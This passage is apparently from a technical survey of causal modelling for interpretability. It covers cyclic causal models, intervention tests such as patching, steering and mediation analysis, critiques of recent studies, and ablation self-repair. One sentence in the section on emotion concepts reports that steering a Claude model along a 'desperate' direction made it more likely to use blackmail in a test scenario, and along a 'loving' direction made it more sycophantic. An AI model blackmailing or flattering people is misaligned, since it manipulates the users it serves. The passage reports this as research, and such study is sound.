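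The models predict different effects of interventions. According to y = 1.04x + w, clamping x at 1 should change y by 1.04, and clamping y at 1 should not change x. In fact, clamping x at 1 changes y by 0.8, and clamping y at 1 changes x by 0.5.

If u and v aren't Gaussian, observational data can reveal more about the model. *Cyclic Causal Discovery from Continuous Equilibrium Data* (Mooij and Heskes, 2013) mentions a family of methods that look for independent noise terms, including some for cyclic models. In this example, requiring independent noise terms would leave two candidates. The first is the true model, and the second solves each of the same two equations for the opposite variable, which gives x = 1.25y − 1.25v and y = 2x − 2u. Each trip around the second model's loop multiplies a change by 2.5, so the values would grow without limit. A researcher who knows that the system settles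 down can therefore rule out the second model.

### When a cyclic model has a solution

Bongers, Peters and colleagues (2016), in *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models*, warn that a cyclic model, unlike an acyclic one, may have no solution, or several. Take this pair:

x = y + u

y = x + v

Substitution gives x = x + u + v. This has no solution unless u + v = 0, in which case it has infinitely many.

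The equations of a linear model can be written together as X = BX + ε, where B is the matrix of direct effects and ε is the vector of outside influences. If the matrix I − B has an inverse, the only solution is X = (I − B)⁻¹ε. For two variables, the inverse exists if the product of their direct effects on each other is not 1.

Bongers and colleagues also point out that an intervention can take away a model's unique solution. It's easy to construct a case by adding a third variable to the pair above:

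x = y + u

y = x + z + v

z = −x + w

This model has exactly one solution, y = v + w, x = u + v + w and z = −u − v, but clamping z at 0 leaves the insoluble pair. Clamping can also make an insoluble model soluble. Clamping x in that pair leaves y = x + v, which has one solution.

Nonlinear models can have several separate solutions. Many neural networks use the function tanh, which keeps values between −1 and 1. The equations x = tanh(2y) and y = tanh(2x) have three solutions, with both variables at 0, about 0.96, or about −0.96. The equations don't determine which one occurs. If the two variables update in turns, the solution they reach depends on where they start, and a brief disturbance can move them permanently from one solution to another.

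To avoid such cases, theorists require *unique solvability*. *Constraint-Based Causal Discovery using Partial Ancestral Graphs in the presence of Cycles* (2020) explains that the equations for a group of variables must have exactly one solution for that group, given the other variables in those equations. A model is called *simple* if this holds for every group. According to Mooij, simple models allow sufficiently weak cycles and keep most of the convenient properties of acyclic models. The loop with effects of 0.5 and 0.8 is simple, but the three-variable model above isn't, because x and y are not uniquely solvable as a group.

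### Reading the equations as an equilibrium

The equations x = 0.5y + u and y = 0.8x + v hold at the same time, but x and y can't each come after the other. One interpretation is that the equations describe the values x and y settle to at the end of a process. Mooij, Janzing and Schölkopf (2013) develop this interpretation in *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models* for processes described by differential equations, which give each variable's rate of change.

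At equilibrium, all rates of change are 0, so each differential equation becomes an equation without derivatives. Mooij and colleagues label each resulting equation with the variable whose rate of change it came from. The labels are needed to predict the effect of clamping a variable, because they identify which equation to replace.

Their example of a well-behaved system is a row of weights connected by springs, with friction, between two walls. Let there be two weights and identical springs, with the walls at positions 0 and 3. Each weight comes to rest midway between its neighbours, so

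q₁ = q₂ / 2

q₂ = (q₁ + 3) / 2

and the weights settle at 1 and 2. Holding the left weight at 0.5 moves the right one to 1.75, and holding the right one at 2.5 moves the left one to 1.25. The influence runs both ways, and the cyclic model predicts both results.

This interpretation requires the system to be *stable*, meaning that it reaches the same equilibrium from every starting point. It must also be stable under each clamp that the model is supposed to cover. A system can have a unique solution without being stable. For example, the rejected candidate with effects of 1.25 and 2 has a unique solution, in which raising x's outside influence by 1 lowers x by 0.67, but if x and y update in turns, they move away from that solution.

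Mooij and colleagues give rabbits and wolves as a case where the interpretation fails. In the standard model of predators and prey, the two populations cycle around an equilibrium forever, so they have no final values for a causal model to describe. Holding the number of wolves fixed stops the cycling. Mooij and colleagues call the resulting state with no rabbits stable for almost any number of wolves, but it is stable only if there are enough wolves. With fewer, the rabbits multiply without limit.

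The equilibrium a system reaches can also depend on where it starts. Blom and colleagues mention chemical reaction networks in which the final amounts depend on the initial amounts, so the standard equations aren't sufficient.

A model's predictions can also fail when it omits a variable involved in feedback. *Robustness of Model Predictions under Extension* (Blom and Mooij, 2020) examines a model of a viral infection with healthy target cells and infected cells. In the basic model, producing more target cells raises the final number of infected cells but doesn't change the final number of target cells. If the model includes a simple immune response that grows when there are many infected cells, extra production instead raises the final number of target cells but not of infected cells. With several more complicated immune responses, extra production affects both.

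Blom and Mooij show that predicted effects survive such additions if every variable is *self-regulating*, meaning that its rate of change depends on its own value. Predictions that an effect is absent are still less secure. An interpretability researcher who studies a recurrent network at equilibrium would therefore have reason to be careful with a missing arrow when the dictionary may lack relevant features.

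### When a clamp needs more detail

The standard clamp assumes that each variable has its own equation, which the clamp replaces. The bathtub doesn't fit this assumption. Mooij (2026), in *Bipartite Graphical Causal Models*, a set of lecture slides, compares two ways of fixing the depth of the water, using slightly more realistic equations:

outflow = inflow

outflow = drain size × √pressure

pressure = gravity × depth

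With an inflow of 2, a drain size of 1 and a gravity of 10, the tub's outflow settles at 2, its pressure at 4 and its depth at 0.4. One way to fix the depth at 0.1 is to seal the tub at that height and keep it full. This replaces the equation that links pressure to depth, so the outflow stays at 2 and the pressure at 4. Another way is to cut the sides down to a height of 0.1 and let the tub overflow. This replaces the equation outflow = inflow. The pressure and the flow through the drain both fall to 1, and the rest of the water goes over the edge.

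Both interventions set the depth to 0.1, but they have different effects. Cutting the sides of the tub also reverses the causal order, so that depth determines pressure and pressure determines outflow. Mooij therefore proposes *bipartite* causal models, whose graphs have nodes for equations as well as variables. In these models, an intervention is defined by the variable, its new value and the equation that the intervention replaces. The bathtub has nine combinations of variable and equation, three of which have no solution because they contradict the remaining equations.

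Mooij's models include ordinary structural causal models as a special case. To use one, a researcher has to know which variables appear in each equation and which are determined outside the model. Each cluster must also have a unique solution.

Kalinin (2026), in *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs*, addresses the same ambiguity by specifying which variable responds to an intervention, whereas Mooij specifies which equation disappears. Kalinin represents a law such as the gas law PV = nRT, where n is the amount of gas, without any direction and calls it a *causal zero*. To define an intervention, one must specify a variable that the experimenter controls and a variable to solve for. The law then becomes an ordinary one-way equation.

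For physical systems in which influence takes time to travel, Kalinin regards a cycle between variables at one instant as an artefact of leaving out time. His *causal differential equations* include time, so the graph of a system approaching equilibrium is acyclic when unrolled over time. He accepts cyclic models as descriptions of equilibria or of a system at a coarser level. Mooij and colleagues had stressed the value of that coarser level. In their account, a variable need not be a measurement at one moment, and a causal graph can describe how fixing some variables changes the final values of others.

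Kalinin's approach seems more natural for an ordinary transformer, because layers take the place of time and researchers already know the unrolled graph. But Mooij's point about clamps applies to concept-level variables too. A researcher could set a model's "confidence" to 0 by clamping a direction at one layer, by clamping it at every layer, or by disabling the attention heads that write to it. All three might give a confidence reading of 0 but affect the rest of the network differently, so a report that "confidence was set to 0" is incomplete unless it says how.

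### Learning cycles from observation

When the equations are not known, *causal discovery* tries to recover the graph from data. Many methods rely on conditional independence, which means that two variables are unrelated given the values of certain other variables.

With only x and y, Gaussian data couldn't reveal the loop. It helps to have two more variables, p and q, that each feed into one side of it:

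x = 0.5y + p + u

y = 0.8x + q + v

Suppose p, q, u and v are all independent. Among cases with the same value of x, p and q are related, because a higher p must come with a lower q or lower noise to give the same x. Among cases with the same values of both x and y, p and q are unrelated, because the equations then determine p + u and q + v separately.

If the four variables are the only relevant ones, and every independence in the data comes from the graph rather than from a coincidence of numbers, then no acyclic graph produces this pattern. In an acyclic graph, x and y would both have to be common effects of p and q, and holding both constant would leave p and q related. So the pattern is evidence of a loop, and it can be found without any intervention.

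Thomas Richardson's *Cyclic Causal Discovery* algorithm of 1996 uses patterns like this. *A Constraint-Based Algorithm For Causal Discovery with Cycles* (Strobl, 2018) explains that it builds on a result by Peter Spirtes, which shows that the rule for predicting independences from an acyclic graph also works for the equilibrium of a cyclic one if the equations are linear and the noise is independent. The algorithm therefore assumes that effects are linear and that the system has reached equilibrium. It also assumes that the data include all common causes of the variables. Two cyclic graphs can imply the same independences between nearby variables and differ only in those between distant ones, so a method for cyclic graphs has to check more combinations of variables than one for acyclic graphs.

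Strobl's own algorithm, *Cyclic Causal Inference*, drops the assumption about common causes and allows for selection bias, where a case's values affect whether it is included in the data. It still requires linear effects and independent noise, and its guarantee assumes that the independence tests make no errors. In Strobl's experiments, it did better than Richardson's algorithm on cyclic systems.

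The rule that Spirtes used can fail for nonlinear loops. Blom and colleagues describe a replacement by Patrick Forré and Joris Mooij that holds much more widely. It predicts fewer independences, so it gives a discovery method less information. Blom and colleagues also show that PC, a standard algorithm for acyclic graphs, can return a graph without a straightforward causal meaning when the data come from a simple feedback system at equilibrium.

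### Learning cycles from interventions

Interventions make the problem easier. Antti Hyttinen, Frederick Eberhardt and Patrik Hoyer developed a method for linear cyclic models. Mooij and Heskes note that it can combine observational and experimental data and allows hidden common causes. The method uses the fact that when an experimenter clamps x, the total effect of x on y is its direct effect on y plus, for each other free variable, the total effect of x on that variable multiplied by that variable's direct effect on y.

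Suppose there is a third variable, z. Clamping x at 1 instead of 0 raises y by 1 and z by 1. Clamping z at 1 instead of 0 raises y by 0.5 and leaves x alone. Write b for the direct effect of x on y and c for that of z on y. The two experiments give

1 = b + 1 × c

0.5 = c + 0 × b

so both direct effects are 0.5. Half of the total effect of x on y therefore passes through z. To learn whether y also influences z, which would create a loop, the experimenter has to clamp y as well.

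Each pair of a clamped variable and a free one gives an equation of this kind. If the experimenter clamps every variable in turn, there are as many equations as unknown direct effects, and one can usually solve them. This works even when variables have hidden common causes, because clamping a variable disconnects it from all its causes, including the hidden ones. The method does require linearity, because if the effect of x on y depends on the value of x, no single number b describes it.

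Mooij and Heskes allow nonlinear effects. They reanalysed measurements of 11 proteins and other molecules in single human immune cells under various chemical treatments. Karen Sachs and colleagues had earlier learned an acyclic network from these data. The network missed three of the 18 connections that biologists expected, and Sachs's team suspected that all three were part of feedback loops.

Mooij and Heskes allow cycles and approximate each nonlinear effect with a separate linear one under each treatment. They assume that the cells are at equilibrium, that there are no hidden common causes, and that the equations have a unique solution under each treatment. Many of the treatments changed how strongly a molecule acted on others rather than the amount of that molecule. The model represents such a treatment by changing the equations of the molecules that the targeted molecule acts on, while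 keeping the targeted molecule's own equation the same.

They found evidence for feedback loops, and the cyclic model described the data more accurately than an acyclic one of similar complexity. But one version of their method shows how easily such methods can find loops that aren't there. It allowed every variable downstream of a treatment to have new coefficients under that treatment. In a cycle, every variable is downstream of every other, so the method favoured one large cycle through all the variables, which left all the coefficients free to change. They replaced this with a version that keeps the coefficients similar across treatments.

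### Applying cyclic models to features

The methods that rely on observation would be difficult to apply to the features of a language model, because they need independent noise, or at least enough independent variation in each variable. In a forward pass without added randomness, all variation in the activations comes from the prompt. The outside influences u and v on two features are then functions of the same text, so there is no reason to expect them to be independent. Features also share causes in earlier layers, which violates Richardson's assumption that all common causes are in the data. Strobl's algorithm could handle hidden causes, but it would still need approximately linear effects.

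Interventions avoid most of this, and they are far easier to perform in a network than in a cell. A researcher could clamp ten supernodes in turn, though clamping every feature in a dictionary of millions would be impractical. Each supernode would first have to be turned into one variable, for example by reading it along a fixed direction, and that variable would have to be clamped at every layer where it occurs. If some copies are left unclamped, influence can still return through them, and the measured effect is no longer the direct effect of a cyclic model.

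Assuming equilibrium is harder to justify. A network that repeats the same computation until its values stop changing reaches equilibrium by design, but a loop in an ordinary transformer may not settle before the last layer.

Researchers could test whether a cyclic model is nevertheless a good approximation. They could clamp all copies of x and read y at the end, then clamp all copies of y and read x. If the results are 0.8 and 0.5, the cyclic model predicts that a lasting push of 1 on x moves x by 1.67 and y by 1.33. If influence passes around the loop only twice before the last layer, x moves by 1.56 instead, which might be close enough for many purposes. If the measured changes are far from the prediction, for example because later layers weaken the effect of y on x, two arrows with one number each don't describe the network, and the researchers would have to return to the unrolled graph,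 which they can measure site by site.

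## Testing direction by intervention

The common methods for measuring effects inside a network differ in what they change and in how much of the causal direction they assume.

### What the common methods measure

*Activation patching* compares two runs on prompts that differ in one respect. For example, *Negative Before Positive* (Venkatesh, 2026) pairs "I just got rejected from my dream PhD program today" with "I just received an email about my PhD program today". The researcher clamps one site in the second run by replacing its activations with those from the first, as in an interchange intervention. If the output becomes more like that of the first run, the site carries information that later computation uses.

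A large effect doesn't show that the patched layer computed the information. In early layers, much of the difference between the two prompts is still at the position of the word "rejected", so patching that position can have a large effect even if the layer contributed nothing to it. If the prompts have the same length, replacing the residual stream at every position gives exactly the first run's output at any layer, because all later computation starts from the residual stream. The effect can therefore differ between layers only if the patch leaves out some positions.

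*Path patching* tests a single connection. A component's input is a sum of earlier outputs, so a researcher can replace one head's contribution to one component's input without changing the inputs of other components. In the earlier example with B = 2A and C = A + 3B, patching only the direct path from A to C would give an effect of 1, and patching only the path through B would give the remaining 6.

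Attribution graphs estimate direct effects for one prompt without running the network separately for each edge. An edge's weight is roughly the source feature's activation times the strength of its connection to the target feature, with attention held fixed. The order of the layers determines the edge's direction. A researcher can check the predicted effect by clamping the source feature in the original network and measuring the target feature.

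In steering, researchers add a multiple of some direction to a model's activations and measure the effect on something later, usually the output. They often find the direction by subtracting the average activation on one set of prompts from the average on another. The direction therefore includes everything that differs on average between the two sets. If steering changes the output, this shows that something in the direction affects the output, but not that the concept it is named after does.

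*Mediation analysis* splits the effect of an intervention X on an outcome Y into a part that passes through a variable M and a remainder. In the simplest linear version, regressing M on X gives a slope a, and regressing Y on both X and M gives a slope b for M. The indirect effect is ab, and its ratio to the total effect is the share that M mediates.

This analysis assumes that M affects Y and doesn't test it. Suppose that the influence actually runs the other way:

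Y = X + e

M = Y + n

Here e and n are independent noise terms with variances of 1 and 0.5. The slope of M on X is 1. For a fixed X, Y varies with e and M varies with e + n, so b is 1/1.5, or 0.67. A researcher who assumed the order X → M → Y would report that M mediates two thirds of the effect, although M has no effect on Y.

### When a reverse test is needed

The rule of reach makes a reverse test unnecessary between two fixed sites. A reverse test is also unnecessary for an effect on the output of the same pass, since the output cannot change the activations that produced it.

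For concept-level variables, showing an effect in one direction doesn't rule out an effect in the other. Suppose increasing a model's confidence at layer 20 makes it less likely to decline a question. The output can't have affected layer 20, but the model may have begun to represent a decision to decline at layer 15, and in ordinary runs this may lower its confidence at layer 20. The intervention would have the same effect whether or not this happens.

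Intervening on confidence and seeing the decision change is enough to show that confidence affects the decision. To show that confidence comes first, or that the influence runs only one way, a researcher also has to intervene on the decision early and measure confidence later.

### Overlapping directions

An intervention test can suggest that one feature influences another when their directions only overlap. Let A and B be directions of length 1, and let a feature's reading be the dot product of its direction with the activations. If A and B have a cosine similarity of 0.2, adding 10 times A to the activations immediately raises the reading of B by 10 × 0.2 = 2. The residual stream carries the added vector to later layers, so the reading of B may still be about 2 higher ten layers later.

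Pushing by 10 along B likewise raises the reading of A by 2. Someone who tests both directions would see what looks like equal influence each way, even though neither feature influences the other.

Comparing the push with random directions of the same length does not solve this. In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, with B. A push of length 10 in a random direction therefore changes the reading of B by about 0.16. The spurious change of 2 is almost 13 times as large, so it would pass this comparison. Random directions can still help rule out the possibility that any disturbance of this size would have the same effect.

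A better control is a set of directions that overlap with B as much as A does. If A has a cosine of 0.2 with B, each control can be 0.2B + 0.98r, where r is a random direction at right angles to B. This vector has length 1 and the same cosine with B. If pushing along A raises the later reading of B by 5 and pushing along the controls raises it by 2, the other 3 must come from how the network responds to A in particular.

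Another option is to push along A − 0.2B, which leaves the reading of B unchanged at the site of the push. But if the two concepts really share a direction, this may also remove part of what the network uses as A. Neither remedy is complete if the network represents B partly along directions that the reading misses.

Adding the vector at one token position and measuring at a later one also helps, because the vector can reach the later position only through attention. But attention can copy the vector along with its overlap with the direction being measured.

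### A two-way design

A fair test of two concepts against each other could go like this:

1. Choose an early layer for the pushes and a later one for the readings, and find directions for A and B in both layers, since a concept's direction may change with depth.
2. Push A in the early layer and read B in the later one. On the same prompts, push B in the early layer and read A in the later one.
3. Match the sizes of the two pushes.
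4. Repeat both tests with random directions and with controls that have the same overlap.
5. Repeat everything for other pairs of layers.

Step 3 has no single right answer. If A varies across ordinary prompts with a standard deviation of 2 and B with one of 10, a push of 10 is extreme for A and ordinary for B. We could push each by one standard deviation and express the readings in standard deviations too, but then the two pushes have different lengths and disturb the network by different amounts. An asymmetry is more convincing if it appears under both kinds of matching and at several push sizes.

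Here are some made-up results for pushes of 10 at layer 10, where A and B have a cosine of 0.2:

| Push at layer 10 | Change in A at layer 20 | Change in B at layer 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Along A | 9 | 5 |
| Along B | 2 | 9 |
| Controls with a cosine of 0.2 to the feature read | 2 | 2 |

A affects B here, because 5 is well above 2. There is no sign that B affects A, despite the raw change of 2. This result holds only for these layers. In the earlier chain A4 → B6 → A8 → B10, the direction of the effect depends on which pair of layers one tests.

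### Confidence and abstention

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use their confidence when deciding whether to answer a question. They gave Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, questions with four possible answers and a fifth option to abstain.

To find a confidence direction, the researchers took 25 questions on which the best answer was much more probable than abstaining and 25 on which the gap was small. They computed the difference between the two groups' average activations at the last token of the prompt. They then pushed the model's activations along this direction on 500 other questions. Without a push, the model abstained on 28.2% of them. It abstained on 66.5% with the strongest push toward low confidence and on 7.0% with the strongest push toward high confidence. These last two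 figures are averages over layers 30 to 40.

So the push strongly affects abstention. It is less clear whether it acts on confidence, because the gap that separates the two groups of questions includes the probability of abstaining, so a direction for "about to abstain" would also separate them.

Kumaran and colleagues used mediation analysis to investigate how the push works. They attribute 67.1% of the effect to a shift in confidence and 26.2% to a change in policy, meaning how readily the model abstains at a given level of confidence. They also find a direct effect of −0.32, which is 39% of the total effect of −0.82. The three parts add up to 132%. As they note, the parts of an effect in a logistic model don't have to add up to the whole, so the 67.1% isn't a share in the usual sense.

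The mediator is a bigger problem because it is calculated from probabilities that also determine the outcome. The mediator is the change in the probability of the best answer minus the change in the probability of abstaining. The outcome is whether the model abstains, and in this experiment the model always picks the most probable option.

Without steering, the average probabilities are 0.37 for the best answer and 0.25 for abstaining. On a question with these probabilities, the model will abstain if steering lowers the gap of 0.12 to below 0, and will otherwise answer. The original gap and the mediator therefore determine the outcome. Because the mediator and the outcome are both read from the same output probabilities, relating one to the other can't show that confidence came first. Kumaran and colleagues list the order steering → confidence → abstention among their assumptions.

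Another part of the study is better evidence that confidence influences abstention, rather than the reverse. The researchers asked the questions without the option to abstain and used the model's confidence in that run to predict whether it would abstain in a later one. For GPT-4o, this confidence had a standardised effect of 0.99, about ten times that of question difficulty or any other predictor tested. A decision to abstain can hardly have affected confidence in a run where abstaining wasn't possible. But this is a correlation between two runs, and a third factor could explain it. For instance, an unfamiliar name in the question could lower confidence and separately lead the model to abstain.

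Kumaran and colleagues also came close to testing the reverse direction, whether the decision affects confidence. They told GPT-4o to abstain if its confidence was below a threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100%. Confidence in these runs already reflected the threshold, so much so that including the threshold added little when predicting whether the model would abstain. They call this confidence "post-decisional" and instead use the confidence from the run without abstention. The finding also means that changing the decision rule changed the confidence reading. But that reading is an output probability, so we can't tell from it whether the decision affects an internal representation of confidence.

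A proper reverse test would push an abstention direction in an earlier layer and measure confidence in a later one. A linear probe could measure it, since one at layer 37 of Gemma explains 58% of the variance in confidence when the model can't abstain. The paper's main text reports no such test. It shows that something close to confidence affects abstention, but doesn't rule out that abstention also affects confidence.

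### Emotions, preferences and choices

In *Emotion Concepts and Their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic recorded Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations while it read stories about 171 emotions, as Williams describes in *Do bots feel bad?* (2026). They computed each emotion's direction by subtracting the average activation for the other emotions' stories from the average for its own. The main axis along which these directions differ correlates at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. Pushing the activations along the "desperate" direction made the model more likely to use blackmail in a test scenario, and pushing them along the "loving" direction made it more sycophantic.

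*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) reports that Sofroniew and colleagues also showed that the emotion directions influence the model's preferences. This doesn't settle whether emotion comes before preference. The model might first compute a preference for an option, and the "joy" direction might record that preference for later layers to use. Intervening on the "joy" direction would then change the model's choices even though, in ordinary runs, the preference came first.

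Williams's summary of the Anthropic study mentions only interventions on emotions. The claim that emotions drive preferences also needs a reverse test, in which researchers change a model's activations along a preference direction and measure the effect on emotion directions in later layers. This looks feasible, since Berg and Kaiser cite work by Gilg and colleagues that found a linear representation of preference and used it to control a model's choices.

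Williams also doubts that the emotion directions function as pleasant or unpleasant states. Pushing "happy" and pushing "sad" both made blackmail less likely, so pleasantness alone can't explain the effect, and Sofroniew and colleagues never pushed along the main axis. Williams thinks the directions could instead represent preferences or judgements of value. If he's right, pushing on an emotion may just be pushing on a preference, with no separate cause and effect to put in order.

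Berg and Kaiser's own experiment is better suited to showing the direction of causation. A model visits two zones with meaningless names, such as K7 and M2, six times each and writes a short passage on each visit. During the visits to one zone, they push the model's activations along a direction that separates pleasant from unpleasant texts. They then stop pushing and ask the model to choose which zone to continue in.

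The push changes what the model writes, which could influence the choice by itself. To isolate any other effect, Berg and Kaiser rerun the model on the same text without the push and compare the two choices. In another version, the model writes without a push, and they apply one only while it processes the finished text. The text is then identical in all conditions, and only the stored activations differ.

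Pushing the model in the more pleasant direction still made it favour the zone more, in proportion to the size of the push. Random pushes of the same size had much smaller effects, centred near zero. The effect of the pleasant direction was robust in five of the seven models.

The pushed activations are at earlier positions in the text than the choice, which can't affect them, so the effect must run from the activations to the choice. It's less certain what the push represents. The effect was about as large when the passages described another person's visit, so the model seems to store something like "this is a good zone" rather than a state of its own. Testing whether choices also affect valence would require fixing the choice and reading valence afterwards.

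### Orders of depth

In *Negative Before Positive*, Venkatesh patched activations from 100 prompts with good news and 100 with bad news into neutral prompts, using three models with between 1 and 3 billion parameters. He measured whether the next word was more likely to be one like "congratulations" or one like "sorry". The patch with the largest effect typically lay at 14 to 27% of the model's depth for bad news and at 53 to 66% for good news.

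This doesn't mean that negative valence influences positive valence, and Venkatesh doesn't claim that it does. Each prompt contained only one kind of news, so the two valences never occurred in the same forward pass, and he never intervened on one to measure its effect on the other. A test of influence would need a prompt with both good and bad news and an intervention on one valence.

The depths are also somewhat uncertain. Venkatesh records the layer with the maximum patch effect, measured as the change in his valence score, but doesn't specify whether "maximum" means the largest rise or the largest change in either direction. The distinction matters for bad news, which should lower the score. If he takes the largest rise, the peaks for bad news would mark layers where the patch did the opposite of what he expected.

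His steering results are also mixed. At one strength, pushing along the good-news direction made 92 to 100% of neutral prompts more positive, depending on the model. Pushing along the bad-news direction had the opposite of the expected effect in the Llama model and a weaker, flatter effect in the two Qwen models.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, draw arrows between features in neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 2B. An arrow runs from the earlier layer to the later one if the two features' activations correlate at more than 0.9 across the tokens of a prompt. Layer order fixes the direction, so these arrows don't need a reverse test. They do need a forward test, because a shared source in an earlier layer could produce the correlation. The residual stream could also carry the same information through both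 layers, with a separate autoencoder at each layer giving it a feature. Clamping the earlier feature would then change the later one, even though no component had computed anything in between.

Deng and colleagues intervene on whole groups of connected features, which they call components. To make the model answer a question about China as if it were about Nigeria, they set the features in the China group to zero and amplify those in the Nigeria group. This kind of switch worked 96% of the time for facts about countries, 75% for translating words and 48% for transforming verbs. These results show that the groups affect the output, often predictably, but they don't test the arrows between features within a group. Deng and colleagues also find that groups for concepts such as China usually begin in the first layer, while groups for relations such as "capital city" are mostly in later layers.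 As with valence, this order doesn't show that one influences the other.

### Experiments that measure both directions

Some researchers steer each concept in a set and measure the effect on all the others. The resulting table contains both the effect of A on B and the effect of B on A.

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, intervened on features related to four properties of sentences: voice, tense, sentiment and domain. These properties have 11 values between them, such as "past" or "science". For each value, they found the feature that correlated with it most, clamped that feature at five times its maximum, and used probes in the final layer to measure the effect on all 11 values.

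They calculate two scores for each value rather than comparing the two directions for any pair. *Selectivity* is the effect of the value's feature on that value, divided by the sum of the feature's effects on other properties. *Independence* divides the same effect by the sum of the effects that other properties' features have on the value. For one kind of sparse autoencoder on Pythia-70M, selectivity averaged 0.29 and independence averaged 0.32, so the combined side effects were roughly three times as large as the intended effect.

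These scores could also give some evidence of direction. Because the numerators are the same, dividing independence by selectivity gives the ratio of the total effect a value has on others to the total effect others have on it. A ratio of 3 would suggest that the value is mostly a cause. But Mueller and colleagues report averages and maxima over all values, so readers can't calculate the ratio for each value. The interventions also aren't matched in size, since five times the maximum may be a much larger change for one feature than for another.

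Overlapping directions could account for some of the side effects. Mueller and colleagues trained one type of autoencoder on the final layer, the same layer their probes read. If they also steered in that layer, the network computed nothing between the intervention and the reading, so that autoencoder's side effects must come from overlap. In every autoencoder they tested by steering two features at once, the combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects. Overlap would produce this pattern, but so would any other linear effect.

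In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) study overlap directly. They built 32 axes from pairs of antonyms, such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard. They pushed a word's activations along one axis and had the model judge the word on another. The more similar the directions of two axes, the more a push along one changed the judgement on the other. For example, pushing "piano" toward "beautiful" should also make the model more likely to call it soft.

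They pushed only at the word's positions and measured the answer at a later position, so the effect had to pass through the network. But if the axes overlap, a push toward "beautiful" is partly a push toward "soft". The result therefore doesn't mean that a representation of beauty causes one of softness.

Cosine similarity also can't show the direction of an effect, because it is the same from A to B as from B to A. Evidence of direction would have to come from effects that the similarity doesn't explain, for instance if pushing "beautiful" affected softness much more than pushing "soft" affected beauty. Kozlowski and Boutyline don't make this comparison, although their data seem suitable for it, since every push is 0.33 times as long as the activations it changes. The comparison would have to use log-odds, because probabilities near 0 or 1 can barely move, as they found with a small Qwen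 model.

The following table lists what each study can support:

| Study | What it orders | Method | Basis for the direction | Reverse test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kumaran and colleagues | Confidence → abstention | Push, mediation analysis | Assumed in the mediation analysis; some support from separate runs | Needed, not reported |
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Emotion → preference | Push | Choices change after the push | Needed, none in Williams's summary |
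| Berg and Kaiser | Valence → later choice | Push that ends before the choice | Order of the text | Not needed |
| Venkatesh | Negative and positive valence | Activation patching | None; orders depth only | Not needed, as he claims no influence |
| Deng and colleagues | Features in neighbouring layers | Correlation, then interventions on groups | Layer order | Not needed, but single arrows lack a forward test |
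| Mueller and colleagues | None; 11 values against one another | Clamp | None | Both directions measured, not compared |
| Kozlowski and Boutyline | None; 32 axes against one another | Push | None | Both directions measured, not compared |

### Redundant causes and broken chains

Even a well-designed intervention can miss a cause when another cause is enough to produce the same effect. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024), Aaron Mueller argues that interpretability relies on a counterfactual idea of causation, in which a component matters if the output would have been different without it. Suppose two heads each write 1 into the residual stream, and a later neuron turns on if the total is at least 1. Clamping either head alone to 0 leaves the neuron on, so by this definition neither head seems to matter.

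Patching in the opposite direction solves this case, because if both heads start at 0, restoring either one turns the neuron on. But restoring one head at a time misses causes that only work together. If the neuron needs a total of 2 from the heads, restoring one head does nothing, while clamping either head at 0 in the original run turns the neuron off. Using both kinds of patch finds the causes in both examples. More complicated cases require interventions on combinations of components, and 20 components have more than a million combinations.

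Another possible reply is that the problem lies in the test, not in the counterfactual idea. Under the definition Geiger and colleagues use, one variable is a direct cause of another if changing the first changes the second for some setting of the other variables. Both heads then count as causes, because each makes a difference when the other is at 0. This reply seems right, but it doesn't make such settings easier to find.

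Redundancy is a particular problem for reverse tests, because a claim of one-way influence depends on finding no effect in the reverse direction. If B and another feature supply the same information to A, clamping B alone would leave A unchanged. A researcher who finds no effect should at least try clamping B together with other likely sources of A. Networks can also compensate for an ablation, which can hide an effect.

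Mueller's other objection is that causal dependence need not carry over from one step to the next. For example, let A be 0 or 1, and let

B = 1 + A

C = 1 if B is above 0, otherwise 0

Even if interventions correctly show that A affects B and that B affects C, A may not affect C. For example, suppose B is always 1 or 2 unless it is clamped, and C is the same for both values. Changing A can then change B without ever changing C, even though clamping B at 0 does change C.

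The same can happen with a loop. A two-way experiment may show that A affects a later B and that B affects a later A even when there is no feedback, because A's later copy may not respond to the particular change that A makes in B. Testing for feedback requires pushing A early, reading A late, and repeating the push with B clamped in between, as in the earlier chain from A4 to B10. In a real network, the residual stream would also carry some of the push directly to the later layer, so the effect that passes through B is the difference in the late reading of A between the two runs.

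## Compensation after ablation

To find out what a component does, researchers often *ablate* it and measure how much the model's output changes. Ablation clamps the component's output to zero, to its average over many prompts, or to its value on another prompt. The result can be misleading because later components also respond to the ablation, often in a way that preserves part of the model's output. Researchers call this *self-repair*.

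The best-known case is in GPT-2 small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues found that three attention heads, the *name movers*, help copy the right name to the output. A model gives every possible next token a score, called a *logit*, before it computes probabilities. On prompts like this one, the right name's logit is 2.57 higher than the wrong name's. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three name movers changes this difference by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate.

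In self-repair, a later component can respond to the loss of an earlier one but, by the rule of reach, can't affect it within the pass. The correction only goes forward to the output, so self-repair isn't feedback, despite its resemblance to a thermostat, which responds to the same temperature that it changes. If anything, self-repair is evidence of a one-way effect, because a later head that changes when an earlier one is removed must depend on it.

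### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) named this compensation after the Hydra, the monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off. They tested a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla-family model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. One layer at a time, they replaced the attention or MLP output with that component's output on other prompts, and measured the logit of the model's top answer.

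The change in this logit is the sum of the layer's direct effect and a *compensatory effect*, which is the total change in what later layers contribute. For most prompts and layers, the ablation did less damage than the direct effect alone would have done, even though later layers lost an input they rely on.

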